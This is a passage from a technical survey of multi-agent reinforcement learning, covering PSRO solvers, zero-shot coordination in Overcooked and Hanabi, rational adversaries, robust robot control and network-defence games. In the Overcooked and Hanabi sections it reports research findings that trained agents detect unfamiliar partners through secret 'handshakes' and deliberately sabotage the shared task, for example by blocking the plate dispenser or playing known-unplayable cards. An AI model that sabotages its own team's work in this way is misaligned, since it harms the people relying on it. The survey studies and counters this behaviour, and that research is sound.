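Because these conditions are linear in σ, linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium of a payoff table with any number of players. But there are usually infinitely many. Marris and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, called the maximum Gini correlated equilibrium, which spreads weight as evenly as the conditions allow. This rule is meant to provide varied training opponents, not high payoffs. Under it, the drivers at the crossing crash about 3 per cent of the time and both wait 31 per cent of the time, so each again earns 0 on average.

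### Joint PSRO

Marris and colleagues built the Joint PSRO algorithm on this idea. It keeps a single distribution over combinations of policies instead of a separate mixture for each player. In the coarse version, each player trains one response to the other players' part of that distribution. The full version needs a separate response for each policy that the device might recommend, because a player can infer something from the recommendation about what the others will do. The population could then double every round, so in their experiments they kept, for each player, only the response with the largest gain.

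The coarse version provably converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the whole game, and the full version to a correlated equilibrium. The proof uses the same argument as the one for double oracle. In the worst case, convergence takes exponential time.

The experiments used exact best responses in three small games:

- In three-player Kuhn poker, which is zero-sum, Joint PSRO converged quickly with several solvers, including some designed for two players.
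- In Trade Comm, two players with hidden items exchange signals and earn a shared reward if they then request matching trades. Every exact coarse correlated solver reached the best possible score. The uniform solver and projected replicator dynamics, the solver that Lanctot and colleagues preferred, made no progress.
- In Sheriff, a smuggler offers bribes to an inspector. The coarse version reached the best total available to it, 13.64 for the smuggler and 2 for the sheriff. The best full correlated equilibrium gives them only 0.82 and 0.

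The large difference in Sheriff comes from the weaker condition on coarse equilibria. Players must commit to the device's advice before they hear it, and some would want to back out afterwards, so the higher total matters only where something holds them to that commitment.

In Sheriff, a solver that always chose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff got stuck in a worse one. Marris and colleagues conclude that a solver has to balance high payoffs against exploration.

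Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, but they do not solve the drivers' original problem. The players still have to agree on a distribution and share a device that draws from it, and two agents from separate training runs have no agreed distribution or shared device.

### PSRO with alpha-rank

Muller and colleagues avoid choosing among equilibria by using alpha-rank, which weights policies by how often a changing population would use them in the long run. Each combination of policies is a point on a graph, and an arrow leads from one point to another if a single player can gain by switching policies. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of going backwards, and alpha-rank weights each point by the share of time the walk spends there.

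In the driving game, arrows lead from the two crashes to "both left" and "both right", and the walk spends nearly half its time at each of these two outcomes. In rock-paper-scissors, the walk keeps cycling. The weights are unique, and finding them only requires solving a system of linear equations.

Alpha-rank does not work reliably with ordinary best responses, because the arrows record only whether a player gains, while a best response also depends on how much. Muller and colleagues give a zero-sum example with five policies. A, B, C and D beat one another by various margins, some of them very large, and X beats all four by a tiny margin. Starting from C, the search adds D, then A, then B. C is then the best response because it beats B by a huge margin, but C is already stored, so the search stops without finding X. With a Nash solver, the search would have found X at this point, because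 A, B, C and D earn at most 0 against their equilibrium mixture, while X earns its tiny margin.

Their remedy is a preference-based response, which chooses the policy that maximizes the weighted share of stored combinations where switching to it would be a gain. X scores 1 and the next best policy, B, scores 1/2. In two-player symmetric games, a search that uses this response always reaches at least part of the set where the random walk ends up. When each player has a separate population, the search can still miss that set unless the oracle has to look for policies that are not already stored.

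The new response is hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes average payoff rather than how often a policy gains. The two goals coincide in symmetric two-player games where every result is a win or a loss. In two-player poker, Muller and colleagues used ordinary best responses, and alpha-rank did about as well as an exact Nash solver. In three-player Leduc poker, alpha-rank reduced the players' summed regret faster than the uniform solver or projected replicator dynamics. As with the drivers, low regret there is weak evidence of how well one player's policy would do against two unfamiliar opponents.

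### How the payoff table grows

Most of these solvers rely on PSRO's payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With 30 policies per player, the numbers are:

| Players | Combinations | New combinations if each player adds a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 61 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 2,791 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 113,521 |
| 5 | 24,300,000 | 4,329,151 |

Li and colleagues ran 200 games for each combination in Deal or No Deal. At that rate, the last step in the five-player case would take about 866 million games. A joint distribution also needs a probability for each of the 24.3 million combinations, whereas five separate mixtures need 150 probabilities in total.

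If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, which reduces the five-player table to 278,256 entries. Some solvers avoid filling in the whole table. ADIDAS, one of the 16 that Li and colleagues compared, estimates an equilibrium from a sample of the entries. Sometimes the main limit is the learned responses rather than the solver. In three-player Leduc poker, replacing learned responses with exact ones cut the summed regret by a factor of about ten.

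### Teams and very large populations

A game between two teams becomes a two-player zero-sum game if each team counts as one player. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) explains that PSRO can look for an equilibrium in which teammates coordinate their random choices. This restores the zero-sum guarantee for each team, as long as its members follow the shared plan. But five teammates with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so training a response for the whole team at once is infeasible in large games. The method in *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) updates teammates one at a time, in a way that in theory never lowers the team's reward, and stores their policies as a team.

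Mean-field games treat a very large number of similar players as a continuous crowd that no individual can influence. A player's payoff then depends only on its own policy and the crowd's behaviour, so the number of players no longer matters. But payoffs may not be linear in the crowd's mixture of policies, and then a table of matchups is not enough. For example, if delays on a road grow with the square of traffic and the full crowd causes a delay of 40 minutes, half the crowd causes 10 minutes, not 20. In *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2021) therefore evaluate whole mixtures directly and search for one that is in equilibrium. They prove that the resulting version of PSRO reaches an equilibrium if payoffs change continuously with the crowd's behaviour and each restricted game is solved exactly. It converged within a few rounds in two small games,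 including a biased rock-paper-scissors where two rival methods failed, but it was much slower than both methods in two larger games.

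## Cooperation in Overcooked and Hanabi, where adversaries sabotage their own team

In Deal or No Deal, the players disagree about how to divide the pool. Players who share a single reward have no such conflict, but they can still fail because they wrongly predict each other's actions. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training an agent to cooperate with partners it has never trained with.

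Overcooked and Hanabi have become the usual tests of cooperation. In Overcooked, two chefs in a small kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. They can get in each other's way, and in one layout a chef has to pass onions to the other. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25.

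Agents trained by self-play do badly with unfamiliar partners in both games. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites agents that scored 20 to 22 points with themselves but only 0 to 5 with agents from other training runs. In Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, Kang, Lee and colleagues measured average scores of 158 for self-play agents paired with themselves and 32 with unfamiliar partners (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026).

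### Why an adversary blocks its partner

An adversary meant to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners can simply refuse to cooperate when the two share a reward. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own interest in the underlying game. In Go, by contrast, an adversary has to win to make KataGo lose.

They illustrate it with a small game in which the victim chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the same payoff. These payoffs fit their description:

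| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Ordinary adversarial training rewards the adversary for lowering the victim's payoff, so the adversary always plays E. The victim learns nothing from this, because both players receive −1 whatever it does. D would be a more useful attack against a victim who always plays A, because it lowers the payoff to 0 but the victim could raise it to 1 by switching to B. If the adversary may use only C and D, the victim's safest policy is to play A and B half the time each, which earns 0.5 on average against either action.

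In Overcooked, one equivalent of E is to stand in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody can finish a dish.

### Incompatible partners and secret handshakes

Sabotage also affects attempts to build a varied set of training partners. Adversarial diversity trains a population whose members do well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. With m policies, it maximizes

Σᵢ [ U(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ/(m − 1) × Σ over j ≠ i of U(πᵢ, πⱼ) ]

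where U(πᵢ, πⱼ) is the average shared reward when policies i and j play together, and λ sets the weight on low cross-play.

Measuring diversity by compatibility is meant to ignore differences that do not matter for cooperation. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of chefs who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A measure based on actions, like some of the diversity bonuses for zero-sum games, would count the pairs as different, yet they could swap partners without losing any reward. *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) used incompatibility as its measure in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, and agents trained with the resulting partners were more robust. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust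 Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman et al., 2023) also uses a measure based on compatibility, and reports better results with unfamiliar teammates who play close to optimally.

But policies can score badly together without having different strategies. Sarkar and colleagues describe a "handshake" in which a chef starts by leaving a plate in an odd place. A copy of the chef picks it up. If the plate stays where it is, the chef infers that its partner is a different agent and sabotages the game. The handshake barely lowers the self-play score, so training does little to discourage it.

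Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured how often this sabotage happens. They trained new agents to be incompatible with each of four existing Hanabi agents. Under the simple method, a new agent played a quarter of its games with the existing agent, with the reward reversed, and the rest with itself. The new agents scored almost 24 with themselves and almost nothing with the existing agent. They also scored close to zero with nearly every other agent, which suggests that they were recognising unfamiliar partners and deliberately losing.

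The researchers confirmed this by counting how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The team loses one of its three lives with each such play, and losing all three ends the game with a score of 0.

Their own method, ADVERSITY, prevents an agent from working out who its partner is. At every turn, the training algorithm replaces the real continuation of the game with an imagined one. With some probability, it treats the existing agent as having made all the partner's earlier moves and has it make the next one. It then redraws the cards that the new agent cannot see so that they fit the existing agent's policy, and reverses the reward. Otherwise, the imagined partner is the new agent itself. The same history can occur in either case, so the new agent cannot make bad moves only when its partner is another agent.

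In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the simple method and the second is for ADVERSITY.

| Existing agent | Score with the existing agent | Score between separate training runs | Sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers hints about rank | 0.00 / 1.94 | 0.64 / 24.09 | 2.36 / 0.06 |
| Prefers hints about colour | 0.01 / 2.98 | 1.36 / 10.93 | 1.14 / 0.10 |
| Imitates human players | 0.00 / 7.48 | 6.22 / 21.38 | 2.17 / 0.05 |
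| Avoids arbitrary signals | 0.00 / 9.07 | 3.39 / 8.33 | 2.04 / 0.09 |

ADVERSITY almost eliminated sabotage, and its agents still cooperated poorly with the agents they were trained to differ from. At least some of this incompatibility was genuine. For example, the agents trained to differ from the one that prefers rank hints consistently used colour hints to point out playable cards. The higher scores between separate runs show that the method tends to find the same alternative each time, though much less reliably for two of the four agents. Training takes so much computation that it is hard to produce a large population this way.

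### Mixed-play, and a game where it cannot help

ADVERSITY relies on hidden cards, so it does not work in Overcooked, where both chefs see the whole kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi for such games. It adds one convention at a time, where a convention is a pair of policies that work together. Each new convention π maximizes

U(π, π) − α × U(π, π*) + β × M(π, π*)

where π* is the stored convention that π cooperates with best, α and β are weights, and M is the score in mixed-play. A mixed-play game begins with a random number of steps in which moves come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. It then switches to self-play without warning, and only rewards after the switch count. A chef who sees that the plate has not moved may be about to play with a copy of itself, so sabotage could now lower its reward.

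Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players move along a line of five positions and score when they land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16 per cent of games between the second convention and the first, and the second convention scored 1.62 out of 2 with itself. With β = 0.5, nobody stepped off and the second convention scored 2 with itself. With β = 1, the second convention began to resemble the first, making identical moves in 24 per cent of games.

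The right weight therefore matters, and Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity does not address the underlying problem. They use a second game with a shared payoff:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

D is worse than C whatever the row player does. A sensible diverse population would have one policy that plays A as the row player and C as the column player, and another that plays B and E. Each earns 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so adversarial diversity gives the population a total of 2. If the first policy replaces C with D, its self-play score falls to 0.9, but the score of one of the two cross-play pairings falls to −1. The total becomes 0.9 + 1 + λ, which is higher than before whenever λ is above 0.1. Lauffer and colleagues used λ = 0.25 in their experiments.

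Each player makes only one move here, so neither can use a handshake. The sabotage comes from the objective, which rewards a policy for choosing a bad action.

### Requiring adversaries to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues' solution, rationality-preserving policy optimization, lets an adversary pursue any objective but restricts the policies it may use. Its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could play:

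maximize Oᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ), subject to πᵢ being a best response to some π′₋ᵢ

where Oᵢ is the adversarial objective. This excludes E in the first game and D in the second. The constraint makes no difference to an attack in a two-player zero-sum game, because the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim.

In some games, the constraint formally excludes no policies. If one chef never passes the onions in a layout where the other cannot reach them, the team scores nothing whatever the other chef does. Every policy is then a best response to the idle chef, including one that blocks the plate dispenser. In practice, though, training with an idle partner gives an agent no reason to learn sabotage, so the policies an algorithm finds depend heavily on how it searches for rational ones.

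### Rational policy gradient

The algorithm, rational policy gradient (RPG), pairs each adversarial agent with a manipulator. The adversarial agent, called a base agent, trains only to earn as much as possible with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective, but it can do so only by influencing what the base agent learns. One update works as follows:

1. Make a temporary copy of each base agent.
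2. Let each copy play with its manipulator, and adjust the copy to increase their reward. Repeat this for a set number of look-ahead steps.
3. Let the adjusted copies play with each other, or with the victim, and measure the adversarial objective.
4. Calculate how a small change to each manipulator would have altered the copy's learning, and through it the objective. Change the manipulator in the direction that improves the objective.
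5. Discard the copies, and let each real base agent take one learning step with its manipulator.

The first game shows why the look-ahead is necessary. Suppose the victim always plays A. The base agent plays D with probability p and C otherwise, while its manipulator, in the victim's seat, plays B with probability q and A otherwise. Together they earn

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and this changes with p at the rate 2q − 1. A learning step of size s therefore moves p to p + s(2q − 1). Before the step, the victim's payoff is 1 − p, which does not depend on the manipulator at all. After the step, it is 1 − p − s(2q − 1), so raising q lowers it. The manipulator learns to play B, the base agent learns to answer with D, and the victim discovers that it cannot handle D. The base agent has no reason to learn E, which also earns −1 with the manipulator.

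A base agent trains with its manipulator but later plays with other agents, and it might do badly with them only because they are unfamiliar. To limit this, partner-play regularization also trains the base agent to a small extent on games with those other agents. Lauffer and colleagues gave these games a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi. They found that lower weights increased diversity and higher weights increased robustness, but a very large weight left the manipulator with no influence.

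They used the method to build five new algorithms. Four extend existing kinds of adversarial training, and the fifth, PAIRED-A-RPG, is a variant of PAIRED-RPG:

| Method | Victim | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| AP-RPG | Frozen | Lower the victim's score |
| AT-RPG | Still learning | Lower the victim's score |
| PAIRED-A-RPG | Frozen | Raise the victim's regret |
| PAIRED-RPG | Still learning | Raise the victim's regret |
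| AD-RPG | None | High self-play and low cross-play scores in a population |

The regret-based methods build on PAIRED, a 2020 algorithm for designing training environments. They train a third agent, the antagonist, with the same adversary, and estimate regret as the antagonist's score minus the victim's. An adversary that sabotages everyone gains nothing, because both scores fall. But an adversary can still cooperate with the antagonist and sabotage only the victim, so these methods still need the rationality constraint.

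AD-RPG trains a small, fixed population of policies together, usually two. PSRO and CoMeDi instead add policies over time and keep the earlier ones. The AD-RPG policies keep changing, so they may forget how to handle earlier partners, and double oracle's stopping argument does not apply.

### What rational adversaries found

In the Overcooked layout Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues compared three ways of training a diverse population:

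| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

Agents trained by the two older methods stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner, so their low cross-play scores are not good evidence of diversity. AD-RPG avoided this behavior, but its two policies were fully interchangeable, which means it had found no incompatible strategies. The researchers conclude that the layout contains very little real diversity.

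Their attack on a frozen agent complicates this conclusion. In the same layout, AP-RPG found a partner that cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The self-play agent's policy relied on both chefs circling the kitchen clockwise, and the adversary went anticlockwise. An anticlockwise chef could do well with a suitable partner, so the layout does have incompatible conventions. The results are consistent if a flexible agent can learn to handle both directions, because then neither convention forces a low cross-play score.

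Lauffer and colleagues also tested how well agents from separate training runs cooperate. They trained five populations of two with AD-RPG and compared them with self-play agents trained with weak and strong rewards for randomness. In Forced Coordination, where one chef passes onions to the other, agents from the two self-play groups could not work together at all. AD-RPG agents receiving the onions did almost perfectly with any partner. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which allow more ways of dividing the work, AD-RPG agents from separate runs also cooperated much better than self-play agents.

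A coin-collecting game tests robustness more closely. Two agents gather red and green coins, then meet, and both score if the coins drawn from their collections match. With AD-RPG, each policy learned to prefer a different colour. When the two policies were paired, they first collected different colours, then adapted and earned some reward. CoMeDi's agents earned nothing when paired. When the researchers added a corner that reduces both agents' reward while either stands in it, CoMeDi's agents learned to use it against unfamiliar partners, and AD-RPG's did not.

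For the attacks on frozen agents, the researchers hid each agent's position from its partner, so neither could react to the other. An attack without the rationality constraint reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, which revealed nothing about the victims. The constrained attacks gave these results:

| Victim trained by | Score in training | Score-based attack (AP-RPG) | Regret-based attack (PAIRED-A-RPG) |
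|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PAIRED, no constraint | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Only the regret-based attack revealed that the agent trained for diversity was almost as vulnerable as the self-play agent. The score-based attack looks for the lowest score a rational partner can cause, so in principle it should have found a partner at least as damaging as the one that left the self-play agent with 0.16. Its result of 0.96 reflects a failed search rather than a robust victim. Training directly against a rational adversary worked better, and PAIRED-RPG lost little of its ordinary score.

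The Hanabi tests used reduced versions of the game, with three or four colours and ranks instead of five. Self-play agents from separate runs cooperated significantly better when training strongly rewarded randomness, probably because they settled on very similar strategies. This surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found self-play agents incompatible with each other in full Hanabi. The agents in these tests had no memory of earlier moves. That and the smaller deck may have kept them from developing specialised signals, so the results are weak evidence about full Hanabi.

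Adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play, and AD-RPG took about three times as long again. Estimates of how one agent affects another's learning are also noisy, so the method needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that it converges to rational policies, and they tested it only with trained agents as partners, not with people.

### Other ways of finding partners

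Cooperative open-ended learning (COLE), a 2023 method, is closer to PSRO. It adds policies to a population in rounds and trains each new one more with the stored policies that are hardest to cooperate with. This is a cooperative counterpart of AlphaStar's prioritized choice of opponents.

Two methods from 2025 search for difficult partners more directly. ROTATE looks for partners with whom the learner has high regret. According to Lauffer and colleagues, it discourages sabotage by mixing the situations that arise in self-play and cross-play, an idea similar to CoMeDi's. The other method restricts the adversary to partners a generative model can produce. If the model has learned only from cooperative play, it should rarely produce a saboteur, but the search will miss any convention the model does not cover.

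Kang and colleagues' method, state-blocked coordination, penalizes training partners for approaching a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen, so they must find another way to do the job. As training goes on, the method increasingly avoids penalizing situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. Kang and colleagues compared it with GAMMA, an earlier method that draws partners from a generative model without an adversary. The table gives average scores when agents from separate training runs of the same method play together. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with finished and half-trained self-play agents.

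| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | GAMMA | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 74 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 142 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 182 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 129 | 160 |

GAMMA did worse than fictitious co-play in all four layouts, although it trained for more than three times as many steps. State blocking, which Kang and colleagues tuned for each environment, did best. But agents that always settle on the same convention would also do well in this comparison, as Lauffer and colleagues' Hanabi agents did.

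*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to create varied partners. One model writes many short descriptions of how someone might play, such as a chef who only carries onions to the pot, and selects those that are realistic and specific. A model turns each description into a Python program. Another model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and an adviser suggests corrections. A neural agent then trains with the finished programs, practising more with those it cooperates with worst.

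The researchers tested the agent with hand-written partners that the language models had not seen. The table shows the average score with each agent's worst partner, over five runs:

| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Collecting food | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
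| Self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |

PopGen had the highest figure in every game, but its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game was negligible. In Overcooked, the benefit varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6, which is larger than the average. The hand-written partners also resemble PopGen's training partners, since both are programs with recognisable roles. This may have favoured PopGen over methods that train with neural partners.

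A separate Overcooked experiment helps explain the gain. When the agent trained with only one or two distinct partners, it failed completely with at least one test partner. Its worst score rose sharply with three or more, but going beyond four added little diversity. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit from population size in a much larger matrix game. With a population of two, every method they tried did far worse with unfamiliar partners than in self-play. Their own method improved markedly with a larger population. It stores the population in one network, with a small separate part for each member.

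PopGen derives its descriptions of partners from the rules of the game and does not search for flaws in the agent it trains. The researchers leave generating partners that target the agent's current weaknesses to future work. Sabotage is much less of a problem because the partners follow plausible descriptions, but nothing directs the search towards failures that nobody thought to describe.

### Tests with people

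Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi with 25 people in Coordination Ring. They trained one agent to play well with itself and imitate eight stored conventions. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25. Mixed-play therefore helped with human partners here, even though it failed to stop sabotage in Lauffer and colleagues' tests.

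In the agent's observations, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which ordinary self-play had found, and the other five mostly followed one of two others. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout. An agent that knew only the most common convention would have worked well with most people much of the time, but it would have had trouble whenever they departed from it.

In Kang and colleagues' study, 40 people played with agents trained by either state blocking or one of six other methods. State blocking scored highest in all five layouts and led to the fewest collisions per delivery. The comparison did not include CoMeDi, RPG or PopGen.

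Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, train a population of partners in many randomly generated kitchens, then train an agent with those partners in similar kitchens. The agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a test with 73 human partners, it scored significantly higher than CoMeDi and four other methods although, unlike CoMeDi, it had never trained in the two test layouts.

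Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choice of actions. Of the four populations measured, CoMeDi's was the most diverse, at 0.429, and Zhang and colleagues' was the least, at 0.299. This measure counts different routes to the same pot as diversity, so it cannot distinguish conventions that matter to a partner from those that do not.

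## Robot control, network defence and program design treated as games

Many systems have to cope with conditions their designers did not test, even when nobody is working against them. A walking robot may meet a strong wind, and a packing program may receive a series of boxes that is hard to pack. Researchers can treat such problems as games by inventing an opponent who chooses the conditions. If the game is zero-sum, the equilibrium guarantee covers only the conditions that the researchers let this opponent create. The same limit applies in network defence, where real attackers exist but the simulated attacker has only the moves its designers gave it.

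### Pushing a walking robot

Engineers often train robot controllers in simulators whose friction and weights differ slightly from those of the real machine. To make a controller less sensitive to these errors, they can train it while an adversary disturbs it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that a controller trained against one adversary tends to overfit to that adversary.

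In this set-up, the simulator adds the adversary's action to the controller's at every step. The controller's motor commands range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's.

If an adversary always sends wind from the north while a robot is learning to walk east, the robot learns to push north and may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. An adversary that picks a new random force at each step is little better, because its pushes mostly cancel out. The robot needs to learn to handle a steady wind from either side without knowing the direction in advance. To train it, the adversary must pick a direction at the start of each walk and keep to it, which the usual kind of policy network cannot do.

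Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries and draw one uniformly at random for each training episode. If the controller adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by pushing differently. The adversaries receive no bonus for diversity and differ only because their networks start from different random weights and learn from different episodes. Unlike PSRO, the method keeps training all the policies and stores no earlier versions.

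The researchers then paired controllers with adversaries from other training runs, much as Lanctot and colleagues did in laser tag. Controllers trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against the others. Controllers trained against three did well against all of them. This might just mean that the three adversaries were weaker, since each had less training, so the researchers also tested the controllers without an adversary, on eight versions of each robot in which some body parts had unusually high friction and others unusually low. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs. The last column covers controllers trained in simulators with randomly varied friction and mass.

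| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one raised the score by 75 per cent for Hopper, but by only 7 per cent for Half-Cheetah and 2 per cent for Ant. Hopper's score peaked at about three adversaries, probably because the total amount of training was fixed, so adding adversaries left less for each.

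Random simulators worked best for two of the robots but failed badly for Half-Cheetah, whose controller learned to do well at low friction at the expense of everything else. Changing the range of friction used in training made random simulators the best method for Half-Cheetah too. The adversaries did not need this tuning.

An adversary that can only add to motor commands cannot reproduce most changes in friction or mass. An equilibrium would therefore not guarantee the gains in the table, and Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a good theoretical explanation for them.

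### Disturbances that change gradually

An adversary that is free to choose any push at each step can send a strong wind from the south-east and, a moment later, from the north-west. Real wind changes more slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore limit both the size of each disturbance pₜ and how much it can change from one step to the next:

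‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so the adversary needs ten steps to switch from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other.

Their method, GRAD, applies PSRO to a population of controllers and a population of adversaries. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues' method, it stores old adversaries, weights them by an equilibrium instead of equally, and lets them distort what the robot senses as well as what it does. The researchers tested it on Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant, the two-legged Walker2d and a humanoid. As in the Street Fighter study, they trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished controller.

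GRAD's controllers were more robust than those from earlier methods to both gradual and unrestricted disturbances. A controller from WocaR-RL, a leading earlier method, kept its balance under unrestricted disturbances but tended to fall to one side under gradual ones.

In principle, a gradual adversary should not do more damage than a perfect unrestricted one, which can make all the same attacks. Liang and colleagues explain that the extra limit leaves fewer attacks to search through, which makes the strong ones easier to find. Earlier tests with unrestricted adversaries had therefore made some controllers look more robust than they were.

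The proof that GRAD approaches an equilibrium assumes a fixed number of possible actions. The robots in the experiments have continuous motor commands, so for them the evidence is purely experimental.

### Defending a simulated computer network

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies a simulated network of up to 10,000 devices. An attacker tries to take control of devices, and a defender tries to protect them. In each move, a player picks a device and an action to take on it. Both players see only part of the network's state, and the game is defined as zero-sum.

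The researchers run double oracle with learned responses for 10 to 15 rounds. Each new attacker or defender policy has an actor network, which proposes actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward they will bring. The critic's task is difficult because it has to evaluate many actions at every step, and the number of possible actions grows with the number of devices.

Their method, MetaDOAR, narrows the choice of devices before the actor and critic run. A small neural network scores each device using its number of connections, whether the player can see it, whether the attacker controls it, and a summary of the player's current observations. The player may then act only on the k devices with the highest scores, where k grows with the logarithm of the number of devices. With 10,000 devices, k is 4. The researchers apply the same filter to the attacker.

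After each step, the method raises the scores of the selected devices if the reward was higher than predicted and lowers them if it was lower. A device can therefore get credit just for being selected when something else went well. The method also saves the critic's estimates and reuses them until the device or one of its neighbours changes.

If the filter never removes an action worth more than Δ above the best one it keeps, the player's total loss is at most

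Δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. In the experiments γ was 0.99, so the loss could be up to 100 times Δ. The bound also assumes that the player always picks the best remaining action, which a learned policy may not do.

The table compares MetaDOAR with DOAR, the same double oracle method without the filter, and with the best of five other learning methods at each size. The scores are average payoffs per device at the final equilibrium.

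| Devices | Devices considered (k) | DOAR | Best other method | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR had the highest score at every network size, although its lead with 10 devices is far smaller than the margin of error. Its memory use stayed at about 1.4 gigabytes as the network grew, while some other methods ran out of memory on the largest networks. Each result comes from only two training runs.

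It is harder to tell whether the defender became more robust. The scores appear to average the attacker's and the defender's payoffs. In a zero-sum game that average would always be zero, so the positive figures are hard to interpret. Even a clear gain for the defender would have been measured against attackers from the stored population. A better test would train a new attacker, without the filter, against the finished defender, so that it could use devices the filtered attackers had never tried.

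### Capture the flag with a hidden flag

Even when the players and their moves are known, a policy may depend on a wrong assumption about the situation. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study capture the flag on a map with three corridors. Three blue agents have 16 moves to reach a flag at the end of one corridor, and two red agents guard it. Red knows which corridor holds the flag, but Blue knows only that the usual probabilities are 10 per cent for the left, 35 per cent for the right and 55 per cent for the middle.

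In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the usual solution for games with hidden information, Blue maximizes its average score under these probabilities. But if Red can influence where the flag goes, the probabilities may change, and a team that prepared mainly for the middle will do badly when the flag is on the right.

Blue could instead maximize its worst score over all locations. This can make it concentrate on a location where it will probably lose anyway. Suppose Blue scores 1 for capturing the flag and −1 otherwise, and has to choose between two plans:

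| | Flag far away | Flag nearby |
|---|---|---|
| **Best possible average score** | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Plan X** | −0.8 | 0 |
| **Plan Y** | −0.9 | 0.8 |

Plan X has the better worst-case score, −0.8 compared with −0.9. But its regret is 0.9 when the flag is nearby, while plan Y's regret is only 0.1 in both cases. A team that minimizes its worst-case regret therefore picks plan Y.

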